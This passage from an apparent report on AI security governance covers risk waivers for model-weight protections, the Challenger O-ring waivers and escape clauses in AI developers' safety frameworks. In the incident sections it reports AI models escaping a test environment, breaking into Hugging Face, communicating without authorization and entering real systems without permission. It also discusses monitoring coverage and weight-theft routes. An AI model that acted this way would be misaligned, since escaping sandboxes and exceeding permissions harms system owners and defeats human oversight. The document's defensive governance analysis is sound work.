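An early warning is also useful. Quinn and colleagues give an example in which staff must install minor security updates within 120 days, and managers get an alert about any still missing after 90. For the cluster, engineers report to the security chief on March 21, the 60th day. If the engineers are behind, the researchers still have a month to move their work elsewhere.

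Some events should end the waiver early because they would make the estimate wrong. On the cluster these are:

- the limit on outgoing data stops working for more than an hour
- somebody copies a more capable model to the cluster
- an intruder appears to have taken over one of the 12 accounts
- anyone opens a 13th account or adds machines.

The waiver also has to specify what happens when it is cancelled or expires, and who is responsible. In this example, the security team removes the weights within four hours of a cancelling event. If the waiver only required the developer to "review" the situation, researchers could keep using the weights during the review. On April 20, software automatically closes the 12 accounts unless the approval system is running, so nobody has to remember to end the waiver.

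### The signature and the register

Because theft by disk is still possible, the proposed ladder of signatories would send this waiver to the CEO and the safety officer. They should sign a plain statement of what they are accepting: "Until April 20, a dishonest researcher could probably steal this model by carrying it out on a disk." It is much easier to sign "I approve the attached request" without reading the attachment. The written opinions of the research head and the security chief, including any objections, stay with the record.

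Finally, somebody enters the waiver in the risk register. NIST's *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for ERM and Governance Oversight* (2025) recommends recording both the risk owner's role and the name of the person who holds it. The role keeps the entry useful after that person leaves, and the name makes it easier to tell later who made the decision. NIST also recommends giving each risk its own number, so that someone reading a company-wide list can trace it back to the original entry. For the status, NIST's example of "risk accepted pending review by the Jan. 24 quarterly risk committee meeting" is more useful than just "waived".

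The repair needs its own entry in the repair plan. In federal practice, NIST doesn't require an entry for a deficiency that the authorizing official has accepted, which makes sense if nobody intends to fix it. Omitting the entry for a temporary waiver would be a mistake, because engineers usually work from the repair plan and the gap would no longer appear there.

### The completed record

The finished record fits on about two pages. Everything in it is invented.

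| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Number and status | RC-4. Waived until April 20, 2027 |
| Control | Weight Security Standard, section 4.2: "Nobody may read or copy model weights until a second authorized person approves the request" |
| Source | Internal standard; also described in the published safety framework |
| Gap | Anyone with a researcher account can open the weight files alone |
| Systems | The 64 machines of the research cluster, and no others |
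| Reason | The approval software breaks the debugging tools. Refusal would stop one project for about three months; two others can move to a weaker model |
| Attackers helped | An outside group that takes over a researcher's account; a dishonest researcher (both OC3) |
| Compensating controls | 12 named accounts; 25 megabytes of outgoing data a day in total; a check of file access every working day; a guard who records visits to the machine room |
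| Test results | Backup bypassed the data limit; fixed and retested. A tester removed the dummy file on a drive; not fixed |
| Yearly chance of theft | 1.0% with the control, 3.0% without it, 1.5% with compensating controls (range 1.0% to 3.0%) |
| Risk added in 90 days | About 0.12 percentage points, and possibly as much as 0.5 |
| Harm if it happens | The thief could run a dangerous model without safeguards, and the developer could not get it back |
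| Early warning | Engineers report progress on March 21 |
| Cancelling events | Data limit down for over an hour; more capable model on the cluster; suspected account takeover; new accounts or machines |
| When it ends | Security team removes the weights within four hours of a cancelling event. Accounts close automatically on April 20 unless two-person approval is working |
| Repair | Software adapted by March 31 and tested by April 13; repair plan item 112 |
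| Risk owner | Head of research, by name |
| Accepted by | CEO and safety officer, by name, with date and signed statement |
| Attached | Opinions of the research head and security chief; full test report |

The entry on test results will probably cause the most argument. A research head may ask to leave out the drive, since the waiver already says a dishonest researcher could steal the weights. But executives read warnings like that every week, and learning that a tester walked out with a copy might make the CEO ask whether the cage could be ready sooner.

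### Adding up risk across waivers

A developer could reasonably accept an extra 0.12 percentage points of risk. But if it kept renewing the waiver for two years, the chance of at least one theft in that time would be about 3.0%, compared with 2.0% if the two-person rule had been working. Each of the eight or so people who signed would have seen an increase of only 0.12 percentage points, although together the waivers would have added about 1.0.

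The same thing happens when a developer has many waivers at once. Suppose it has 20, each of which adds a 0.5% yearly chance of theft. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a theft within a year is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Managers who would never accept a 9.5% chance in one decision might accept it across 20 small ones, particularly if a different manager signs each.

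Real waivers are rarely independent. If all 20 gaps could be exploited only by someone who had broken into the company's central login system, one break-in would expose them all, and the total might be little more than 0.5%. Gaps can also combine and raise the total, as when a cluster without two-person approval sends its files to a backup system without a data limit. The 9.5% is therefore a rough warning about the size of the list and could be too high or too low.

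NIST advises risk managers who are combining registers to merge duplicate entries first, since different teams often describe the same risk in different words. In NIST's example, three departments have each recorded the theft of documents by outsiders. If some of them have reduced the risk and another has accepted it, the combined entry has to show both responses. At an AI developer, it would make sense to group waivers by the model they expose, and then by the route a thief would take, so that the cluster and the backup system are listed together.

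A developer could also cap the total risk in advance, for example by deciding that all the waivers around one model may add no more than 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of theft. Four waivers of 0.5 points would reach the cap, and a fifth research team would have to wait until one of them ended or persuade another team to fix its gap. Teams would then have a reason to care about each other's waivers, but also to underestimate the risk from their own, so the security team has to make the estimates. If several waivers concern the same missing software, it's usually better to fix the gap once for everybody. NIST makes a similar point about shared risks that call for a central response.

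### Estimates without a base rate

This arithmetic starts from figures that nobody can check. An insurer can estimate how often houses burn down because many house fires have been recorded. RAND had counted only one or two leaks of leading models by 2024, which is too few to estimate a rate. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that estimates based only on detected attacks would systematically understate how often advanced attacks happen and how feasible they are.

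The team's figures of 1.0%, 1.5% and 3.0% are therefore judgments. The waiver would add 1.2 percentage points in 90 days if all three were ten times too low, and 0.012 if they were ten times too high. A signatory who would accept the waiver at one of those results and refuse it at the other shouldn't base the decision on the team's estimate.

There is still a case for writing numbers down. Nobody can add up 20 waivers marked "low", or see from that word that two years of renewals carry about eight times the risk of a single waiver period. Numbers also reveal disagreements that words can hide. RAND asked its experts for scores, showed them the tentative results, and later brought them together in workshops. A developer could do something similar with five people who know the cluster. If their estimates ran from 0.1% to 10%, the signatory should see the full range, because an average would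 hide it. Comparisons between estimates are also more reliable than the estimates themselves. It's hard to know whether the chance of theft is 1% or 5%, but fairly easy to defend the claim that it rises when one person can open the files alone.

Using attacker classes, the waiver can describe the risk to the signatory without relying on a probability. During the waiver, the cluster should still stop a criminal group from taking the model over the network, but it probably wouldn't stop a researcher from taking it on a disk. The signatory can compare that with what the developer has promised to defend against. The classes are less reliable for the most capable attackers, because RAND's experts agreed much less about what leading states can do than about what criminals and insiders can do.

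RAND warns against judging the threat from state attackers by what an attack would cost, as some people prefer to do. States often already own the tools they need and can reuse them for much less than the purchase price. If a suitable software exploit sells for $500,000, a state unwilling to spend that much may still be a threat.

Test results are the best evidence the signatory will have about this particular cluster. A tester who gets the dummy file out proves that the route exists, but how much a failure means depends on how good the testers were and how much help they had. For SL3, RAND wants a very capable outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and the code, and employee login details. Two staff members with a fortnight are a much weaker test, so their failure to get past the data limit should reassure the CEO only a little. Their success with the drive should count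 for more than the 1.5%, because it shows that this route is open and that one person can use it. The CEO has to decide whether 12 researchers and a guard are enough protection until April.

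## Reviewing, renewing and ending a waiver

The waiver for the hypothetical research cluster ends on April 20, 2027, and the engineers must report their progress to the security chief on March 21. Suppose they are two months behind, and the research head asks for another 60 days. If the CEO and the safety officer signed the January record again with a new date, they would be accepting a risk in May and June on evidence from January.

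### What a renewal has to recheck

Somebody from the security team should count the machines and accounts on the cluster, because the research head may not know that a colleague has added a few. Reviewers should also check whether the one project that justified the waiver still needs the model. If that project has finished or can now use a weaker model, there is no reason to renew the waiver.

The testers should then repeat their tests of the compensating controls. In January the nightly backup got around the limit on outgoing data, and a new backup system could do the same in March. The reviewer also has to ask how much of the activity any monitoring covers, because staff could truthfully describe activity as monitored even if only a small fraction is checked. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents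 take, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools.

A renewal should also require any safeguard that has become available since the waiver was first signed. The developer accepted the risk of theft by disk in January partly because a locked cage couldn't be ready before May. A waiver that runs until June 19 should make the cage a condition from the day it is finished.

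Finally, the request should state the added risk since January 20 as well as for the next 60 days, because small additions accumulate. Based on the January estimates, the added risk is about 0.2 percentage points since January 20, compared with 0.08 for the next 60 days alone.

### Who may renew

Nebraska and GitLab both send renewals to the approvers who handled the original request. These approvers know the case, but they have already accepted the risk, so refusing a renewal can feel like admitting a mistake.

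A developer could let the original signatories renew a waiver once and send any further renewal one level up the proposed ladder. For the cluster, that means the board, with the consent of the outside trustees. Directors can ask why a three-month job is late for the second time, or whether it needs more engineers, without understanding debugging tools. The research head will also know months ahead that a second renewal would go to the board, which is a reason to finish the job before then.

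If the risk has risen, the renewal should go straight to whoever signs at the new level. If the cage lowers the risk to minor, the research head and the security chief could sign under the approval ladder, but the CEO and the safety officer should still handle the first renewal because they agreed to the April date and are well placed to ask why it slipped.

Managers will respond to this rule by asking for longer waivers at the start. A cap on the total time helps, for example one year from the day the gap first appeared in the register. After that, the developer has to fix the gap, take the weights off the cluster, or openly change the rule.

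If nobody has signed by April 20, the accounts close. An automatic grace period would repeat OPM's mistake with its lapsed authorizations.

### Events that force an early review

The January waiver lists events on the cluster that cancel it outright. Other events, many of them outside the cluster, cast doubt on the estimate without showing that it is wrong. After one of these, the signatories could have five working days to confirm the waiver in writing, and it would lapse if they didn't.

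A more capable model is the clearest reason to reopen a waiver. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April 2026, partly because the company's Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The drive took priority over research where necessary, and about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. A developer that concludes a model could attract such attackers should reopen every waiver that affects that model.

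Internal use of a model has to trigger the waiver review, because some models never reach the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding and other work. If waiver reviews began only when the company prepared a release, that model would never trigger one. Anthropic does review models before wide internal use, though thezvi notes that this review is much shorter than the one before a release. It would still be a good time to list the waivers on every system that will hold the new weights.

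An incident at another company can also be a reason to review a waiver. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records two days later. Anthropic found three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems without permission. The earliest dated from April, so the problem had gone unnoticed for about three months.

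A security improvement can also be a reason to review a waiver. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes off other ways to obtain or copy its models' abilities. The team that closes one of those routes may not realize that it has made the research cluster a more attractive target.

The failure of a compensating control should reopen a waiver, even after engineers repair the control. Anthropic investigated its July incidents and concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The cluster depends almost as heavily on its data limit. An outage of more than an hour cancels the waiver, but three ten-minute outages would also suggest that the January estimate was too optimistic.

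### Proving that a gap has closed

When the engineers say the approval software works, someone else should try to bypass it. A tester logs in on each of the 64 machines and tries to open the weight files without anyone else's approval, using the normal tools, the debugging tools and an administrator's account. Every attempt should fail. Approved requests should also succeed without much delay, or researchers will look for ways around the software. The compensating controls stay in place until the tests are over, and the security team then checks the access logs for 30 days before closing the entry.

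Anthropic has used similar conditions. In April 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before the company used it in another training run. The teams in the April security drive also had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to their usual work. Criteria like these are better than a deadline because a deadline can pass without anyone fixing the problem.

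Anthropic found that human reviewers in the certification process had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Closing a register entry as "not a real problem" should therefore require as much evidence as closing it as "fixed".

A repair can also miss some of the causes. thezvi quotes Anthropic's admission that it found more sources of a recurring training error after believing it had removed almost all of them. In a separate case, filters meant to keep certain documents out of the training data failed unnoticed for several generations of models. A developer can guard against such failures by retesting a random sample of closed waivers after six months.

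Some waivers end without anyone fixing the gap. If the developer moves the weights off the cluster, the tester has to look for leftover copies, including in backups. If the developer drops the two-person rule for research machines, the register should record "rule changed" and who approved the change, because marking every ended waiver "closed" would make abandoning a control look the same as fixing it.

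### Measures of a process in trouble

A few counts can show whether the whole process is working. The warning signs below are suggestions and don't come from a standard.

| Measure | How to count it | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share renewed | Renewals divided by all waivers that reached their end date in the period | More than half |
| Median age | From the day somebody first recorded the gap | Rises every quarter |
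| Past end date | Expired waivers where the activity continues | Any |
| Refusals | Requests that the signatory rejected or cut down | None in a year |
| Gaps without a waiver | Missing controls that spot checks find outside the register | Rising, or nobody has checked |

Managers can reduce the number of overdue waivers by renewing them, but this worsens another figure, the share of waivers renewed. Suppose 12 waivers reach their end date in one quarter. Engineers fix three gaps, managers renew eight waivers, and one waiver expires while the machines keep running. The share renewed is 67%. If a manager renews the overdue waiver as well, none are overdue, but the share renewed rises to 75%.

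If staff count a waiver's age from its latest signature, a waiver that managers renew every 90 days never looks older than 90 days, even when the gap has existed for two years. Adding many new waivers also lowers the median age while the old ones remain open, so the report to executives should include the age of the oldest waiver.

A short list of waivers isn't always a good sign. Engineers who expect a refusal may have stopped requesting them, and only spot checks would reveal that.

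### The Space Shuttle's booster joints

NASA reviewed its best-known waiver before every flight, but this did not prevent a disaster. Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints in the Space Shuttle's two booster rockets against hot gas, which the designers had expected never to touch the rings. On January 28, 1986, one of the joints failed on Challenger, and all seven people on board died. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) is the official account of how NASA and the booster contractor came to accept more and more damage to the rings.

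| Flight | Damage | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1981 | Gas wore away 0.053 inches of a main ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| February 1984 | Wear on two main rings | Managers accepted wear of up to 0.090 inches, the predicted maximum, because a ring had sealed in the laboratory with slightly more |
| January 1985 | Gas got past a main ring and heated the backup ring | The contractor called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
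| April 1985 | A main ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup ring was worn too | NASA imposed a launch constraint |

Under NASA guidance from 1980, a launch constraint was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved a serious open problem or had enough reason to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, imposed a constraint in July 1985 and then waived it himself for every flight that followed. He told the Rogers Commission that a constraint meant presenting data to show that the damage was still within earlier experience. This standard was far easier to meet than the one in NASA's guidance, because it allowed a launch even if the problem was likely to recur, as long as it wouldn't be much worse than last time.

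NASA launched six flights under these waivers before Challenger's final flight. The Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's rules required staff to report constraints to the next level of management. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone. But the readiness papers for Challenger's final flight, which were several inches thick, did not mention the rings, and two entries in the tracking system wrongly listed the problem as resolved.

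The case for continuing to fly also depended on a compensating control that itself did harm. Technicians tested each joint for leaks with compressed air, and managers thought a higher pressure would reveal a bad seal. But the air also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. In the nozzle joints, near the rear of the booster, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in pressure and to 88% after the second. Witnesses from NASA and the contractor said they had known the holes could contribute to the damage.

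The constraint covered only the nozzle joints, but Challenger was lost when a field joint, which connects two segments of the booster, failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked why the field joints had no constraint, since the damage had shown that NASA's predictions were unreliable. Mulloy replied that wear on a backup ring was new and that engineers had seen it only in the nozzle. The field joints had been flying since March 1983 under an earlier waiver of the rule that critical parts need a working backup. A manager who approved that waiver told the Commission he had assumed the backup ring would work most of the time.

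The waivers alone don't explain the accident. On the evening before the launch, the contractor's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather, and their managers overruled them. But tests in 1985 had already shown that cold made the rings slow to spring back. At 50°F, a ring failed to regain contact with the metal within ten minutes, and the forecast for the launch was about 26°F. If the waivers had listed a minimum temperature as a cancelling event, the engineers wouldn't have had to win an argument that night. (A manager could have waived the temperature limit as well, though probably not without senior officials hearing of it.)

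#### Diane Vaughan's explanation and its critics

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, including the procedures for waivers, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them under pressure to launch. Each time a booster came back with damaged rings, engineers and managers studied the damage, decided it was acceptable, and used it as the baseline for the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

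Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that she had substituted culture for power. In his view, managers had used their authority to override engineers who understood the danger. A July 1985 memorandum by Roger Boisjoly, one of the contractor's engineers, is evidence for this. He warned that a failure in a field joint could kill people, so the damage hadn't come to seem normal to him.

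But Boisjoly also told the Commission that laboratory results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances, meaning conditions that earlier flights had already covered. He gave the clearest warning, but he had accepted part of the reasoning behind the waivers. Vaughan's explanation fits the six waivers well, but it fits the evening before the launch less well because by then managers had an explicit recommendation not to launch.

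If Vaughan is right, honest and competent people can renew a bad waiver for years, so reviews should include someone who has never signed the waiver and who compares the risk with the original rule. If Perrow is right, that person also needs the power to refuse renewal. A developer can provide both fairly easily. It can also set a limit in the first waiver on how much failure it will tolerate, and forbid anyone to raise that limit at renewal.

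### Biological filters that never ran on contractors' traffic

Unlike the shuttle managers, who knew they were granting waivers, Anthropic didn't notice from May 2025 to April 2026 that its filters against biological weapons were off for contractors' traffic. The contractors worked for human-feedback vendors, outside companies whose workers talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. The vendors vetted these workers themselves, often without any screening that could have stopped even the less capable attackers.

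The accounts by The Next Web, ai.rud.is and thezvi don't mention anyone approving the exemption. Somebody may well have approved the internal-use setting behind it, but the setting's spread to contractors looks more like an accident than a decision. If so, the exemption had no owner or end date, and nobody had to check in autumn 2025 whether it was still needed.

Anthropic had an opportunity to find the gap when it published its first Risk Report in February 2026, about nine months after the gap opened. But by its own later account, it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. A review that starts from a list of known exceptions or risks will miss anything not on the list, so reviewers have to start from the systems instead. Staff could list every route by which people reach a model and send a harmless test request down each one, written so that the filter should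 block it. Doing this monthly would probably have exposed the gap by the summer of 2025.

The same setting had switched off the logging, so the lack of warnings could have looked like a lack of misuse. If a system handles millions of exchanges without recording a single flag, someone in security should investigate.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had one of its models read every message people had sent in the affected period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clear misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either peaceful or harmful purposes. This is fairly reassuring about the outcome, provided the model didn't overlook much.

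Anthropic raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low" and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. A developer that finds one exemption outside its register should likewise assume there are more and look for them.

### A warning at OpenAI that went no further

Noticing a problem isn't enough if nobody has to act on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) says OpenAI has acknowledged that an internal team had seen its models communicating without authorization as early as late May, but that the significance of this was not escalated. Casar isn't a neutral source, because he was pressing Anthropic to disclose more about its own incidents, but he is relaying OpenAI's own admission.

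The team had seen models get around a restriction, but no named person had to fix the restriction, stop the work or accept the risk in writing. As far as Casar's account goes, nobody made that decision in May. Nobody can know whether making it would have prevented the break-in.

A rule that staff must report "significant" problems would not have helped much, because the team would first have had to recognize that this one was significant. On the evening before Challenger's launch, the procedure similarly let Stanley Reinartz, the manager who heard the engineers' concerns, judge whether to report them to the next level of management. He confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to.

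A developer could set deadlines instead. Anyone who sees a required control fail makes a short entry in the register, and never has to prove that the failure matters. The security team names an owner within one working day. The owner has ten working days to fix the gap, stop the activity or request a waiver, and can apply emergency limits in the meantime. If the owner misses the deadline, the entry goes automatically to the owner's manager, and ten days later to the CEO.

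This will send some trivial problems to busy executives. The owner can prevent most of these escalations by closing each trivial entry with a one-sentence explanation and supporting evidence, which a second person can check in a few minutes. Casar also asked Anthropic for its rules on when staff must escalate an incident to its leaders, and in September he wrote that Anthropic had not fully answered.

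## Telling a waiver from an escape clause in a safety framework

Suppose the research cluster has run on waivers for a year and the approval software still doesn't work there. The developer can remove the weights from the cluster or change the rule. If the rule comes from a published safety framework, the developer may not have to change it, because many frameworks contain an escape clause that permits departures from their rules.

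A waiver leaves the rule in force. If a cluster has a waiver from a two-person rule, for example, the risk register still records that the cluster fails the rule, and anyone who keeps using the weights after the waiver expires is breaking the rule. Once a developer has used an escape clause, there may be no failure to record, even though the weights are just as easy to steal.

Using an escape clause is sometimes right, because some rules are mistakes and renewing a waiver of a bad rule every 90 days wastes time. But a company that drops a rule because the rule was wrong can publish the same explanation as one that drops it to avoid failing an audit.

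### Five routes around the two-person rule

The developer could keep using the cluster without a waiver in at least five ways:

- Narrow the list of attackers. If the framework no longer covers dishonest researchers, theft by disk stops counting as a gap.
- Amend the policy. The developer could limit the two-person rule to its main data centres, or raise the capability threshold so that the model on the cluster no longer needs the rule.
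- Invoke a marginal-risk or competitor clause. The developer argues that a rival guards an equally dangerous model less well, so a repair would barely reduce the risk to the world.
- Report the departure afterwards. Researchers carry on, and the company mentions the gap in its next public report.
- Replace the list of controls with a general argument. The framework then asks only for a convincing case that theft is unlikely, and the limit on outgoing data might be convincing enough without two-person approval.

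The table compares these routes with a waiver. The first row follows the proposed ladder of signatories for a serious gap on the cluster. The other rows follow the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

| Route | Who approves | Does the gap stay visible? | Does it expire? | Does the public learn beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | CEO and safety officer | Yes, in the risk register | Yes, on a set date | Usually not |
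| Narrowing the attackers | Board, because the policy has to change | No | No | Yes, but possibly only on the day |
| Amending the policy | Board, after consulting the Trust | Only in the change log | No | Yes, but possibly only on the day |
| Marginal-risk argument | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role | Partly, because the company must admit significant absolute risks | No, but the next Risk Report has to assess the risk again | No, because publication follows approval |
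| Reporting afterwards | Not stated | Yes, once the report is out | No set date | No |
| General argument | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | Often not, because there is no list to check against | No, but the next Risk Report has to assess the risk again | No, because publication follows approval |

The waiver does badly in the last column because developers keep their registers private, so outsiders normally never hear of one. Anthropic, by contrast, has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect and log the differences. An amendment is therefore more open to the public than most waivers. But nobody has to justify an amendment again after 90 days, and an engineer who checks the cluster against the amended policy will find nothing wrong.

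Reporting a departure afterwards comes closest to a waiver, because the rule stays in force and the company names the gap. Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports will cover noteworthy departures, including temporary ones, and discuss how they affected overall risk. By then the company may have been running that risk for months, and if somebody stole the weights early on, it would be too late to correct the decision.

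Gaps are hardest to find when a framework asks for a general argument instead of specific controls. A junior auditor can see that a cluster lacks two-person approval if the framework lists it as a requirement. But if the framework asks for a strong case that theft is unlikely, the missing approval becomes one consideration among many, and whoever writes the case can give more weight to the others.

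### The shortfalls of October 2024

Anthropic's record has examples of most of these routes. When it released the second version of its policy in October 2024, Anthropic also reported "a small number of instances" in which it had fallen short of the full letter of the first version. None concerned the security of weights, but they show how a developer can handle a rule it has failed to meet.

| Shortfall | What Anthropic did about it |
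| --- | --- |
| Staff finished a round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
| Staff replaced placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, although one reading of the policy required an update | Removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities | Began tracking such omissions |
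| Staff hadn't designed the tests in one area to show a sixfold margin in scale before a model became dangerous | Replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

In three of the four cases, the company changed the text of the policy, and its reasons were respectable. Staff had used the three extra days to get better results. The company also said its techniques couldn't yet give confident predictions about a sixfold margin, and a company shouldn't keep a rule that nobody knows how to follow.

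Under a waiver process, someone would have approved a three-day extension before the deadline passed. The move to six months would have needed a separate justification, since being three days late is a weak reason to double the interval between tests. Anthropic did give one, saying that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. But without a waiver process, the company found its own shortfalls, judged that they posed minimal risk, and wrote the next rule.

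Anthropic concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to get better at tracking its compliance with them. But more flexible rules are harder to break, so even with better tracking, Anthropic may find fewer breaches without having become more careful.

### Sophisticated insiders and the ASL-3 standard

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended its weight security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 Security Standard. It called the change a "minor revision" and activated the ASL-3 protections on May 22. Besides its arguments about jailbreaks and the small number of employees who could steal a model, Anthropic argued that the danger from a model that could automate research generally came from the model sabotaging the company's work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal it.

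The company had clarified in October 2024 which attackers the standard covered, and it had revised the policy again in March 2025. It could have excluded these insiders on either occasion, but it did so only eight days before the standard took effect. Perhaps the engineers preparing for activation looked harder at the threat and realized that the requirement was wrong, or perhaps they realized that they weren't going to meet it. The public evidence fits both explanations, and both could be true.

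With a waiver, Anthropic would have activated the protections and recorded something like "Until September, these controls won't reliably stop a sophisticated insider." The exclusion, however, had no end date. Anyone who later checks Anthropic's controls against the amended standard can find full compliance and, unless they read the change log, not learn that the standard was once stricter.

It also left room for a dispute about who counts as an insider. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably failing to meet its security commitment. The company keeps its weights in data centres owned by cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, so the weights can't be safer than those providers' staff and buildings allow. The standard still promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka said a cloud provider could form such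 a team and give it direct access to the machines, and that Anthropic could hardly stop it.

Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, replied briefly that the May amendment had dealt with this concern. He seems to mean that the company counts senior people at a cloud provider as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard does not cover.

That reading fits the definition, which covers anyone with standing access to systems that process the weights, but it fits the published reasons much less well. Anthropic justified the exclusion by pointing to the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model. The staff of several much larger companies are a different group, and some of those companies build competing models. The exclusion may still be sensible, because a large cloud provider would risk its whole business by stealing from a customer, but Anthropic didn't make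 that argument when it changed the footnote.

Habryka couldn't prove a breach because he couldn't inspect the controls, and a brief reply wasn't enough to rule one out. A waiver has to list the systems it covers and the attackers who benefit from the gap. If Anthropic had written one in May 2025, at least its staff would have known whether the waiver covered the cloud providers.

### What version 3 replaced

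Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It withdrew that promise in version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026.

Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. It argued that if one developer paused to build better safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Unlike a waiver, which responds to an existing gap, version 3 removed an obligation in case it became too burdensome to keep.

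The policy now separates the company's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, of which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The recommendations are demanding and include security at RAND's SL4 and protection against insiders up to the CEO. Mowshowitz approved of both in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi. But it is easier for a developer to recommend strict measures when the recommendation doesn't bind it.

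#### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix restores part of the old promise in two situations, both involving *highly capable* models (those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research).

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

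Neither commitment applies between the two cases, when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy to prepare for that situation. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but this is a statement of intent, so the company can't breach it.

Both commitments require good evidence about other companies, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether they apply. A federal authorizing official who can't tell how large a risk is can refuse to sign. But if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, no commitment to delay takes effect.

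The marginal-risk clause has more safeguards. If Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must also publish a comparison of its models and safeguards with its competitors', an account of how the comparison affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. A research head who wanted to keep the cluster running because a rival's security was worse would have to do far more under this clause than to get a waiver.

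#### Arguments in place of lists, and a moving threshold

Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework tied each capability level to a list of required safeguards. Anthropic now finds such lists "overly rigid" for future models and asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for existing dangers, although the specifics may change. Two-person approval is one of those protections, so the gap on the cluster would still count as a departure. A gap in some future safeguard might not count, because no list would have named it.

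The company is open about one cost of this approach, which is that two developers may disagree widely about what makes a good argument.

Anthropic revised version 3 four times between April and July 2026, making some rules stricter and others looser. Since April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Since July 8, Anthropic has had to share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, but it has also had to disclose that redactions exist.

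Two of the four revisions reworded the threshold for automated research. In July, the company added that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that it wanted to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI and had found this hard to define. That is believable, since the definition has several conditions and still needs footnotes. But changing a threshold can have a larger effect than changing a control, because the threshold determines whether the control is needed at all.

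### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that these four developers published in 2025 also have escape clauses, and they differ a good deal.

| Developer and version | What the company may do | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its required safeguards after another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer |
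| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its adoption of the framework's measures depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | No stated test |
| Meta, February 2025 | Protect even its most dangerous models against theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | No stated test |
| xAI, August 2025 | Release a model despite a poor result on a risk benchmark if the expected benefits outweigh the risks | The company's own judgment |

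OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of the four. It applies only after another company has acted, and OpenAI has to tell the public. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but this is easy if that developer has almost none. Google's clause used the same reasoning as Anthropic's version 3 a year earlier, but it included no procedure for deciding when other developers have done too little.

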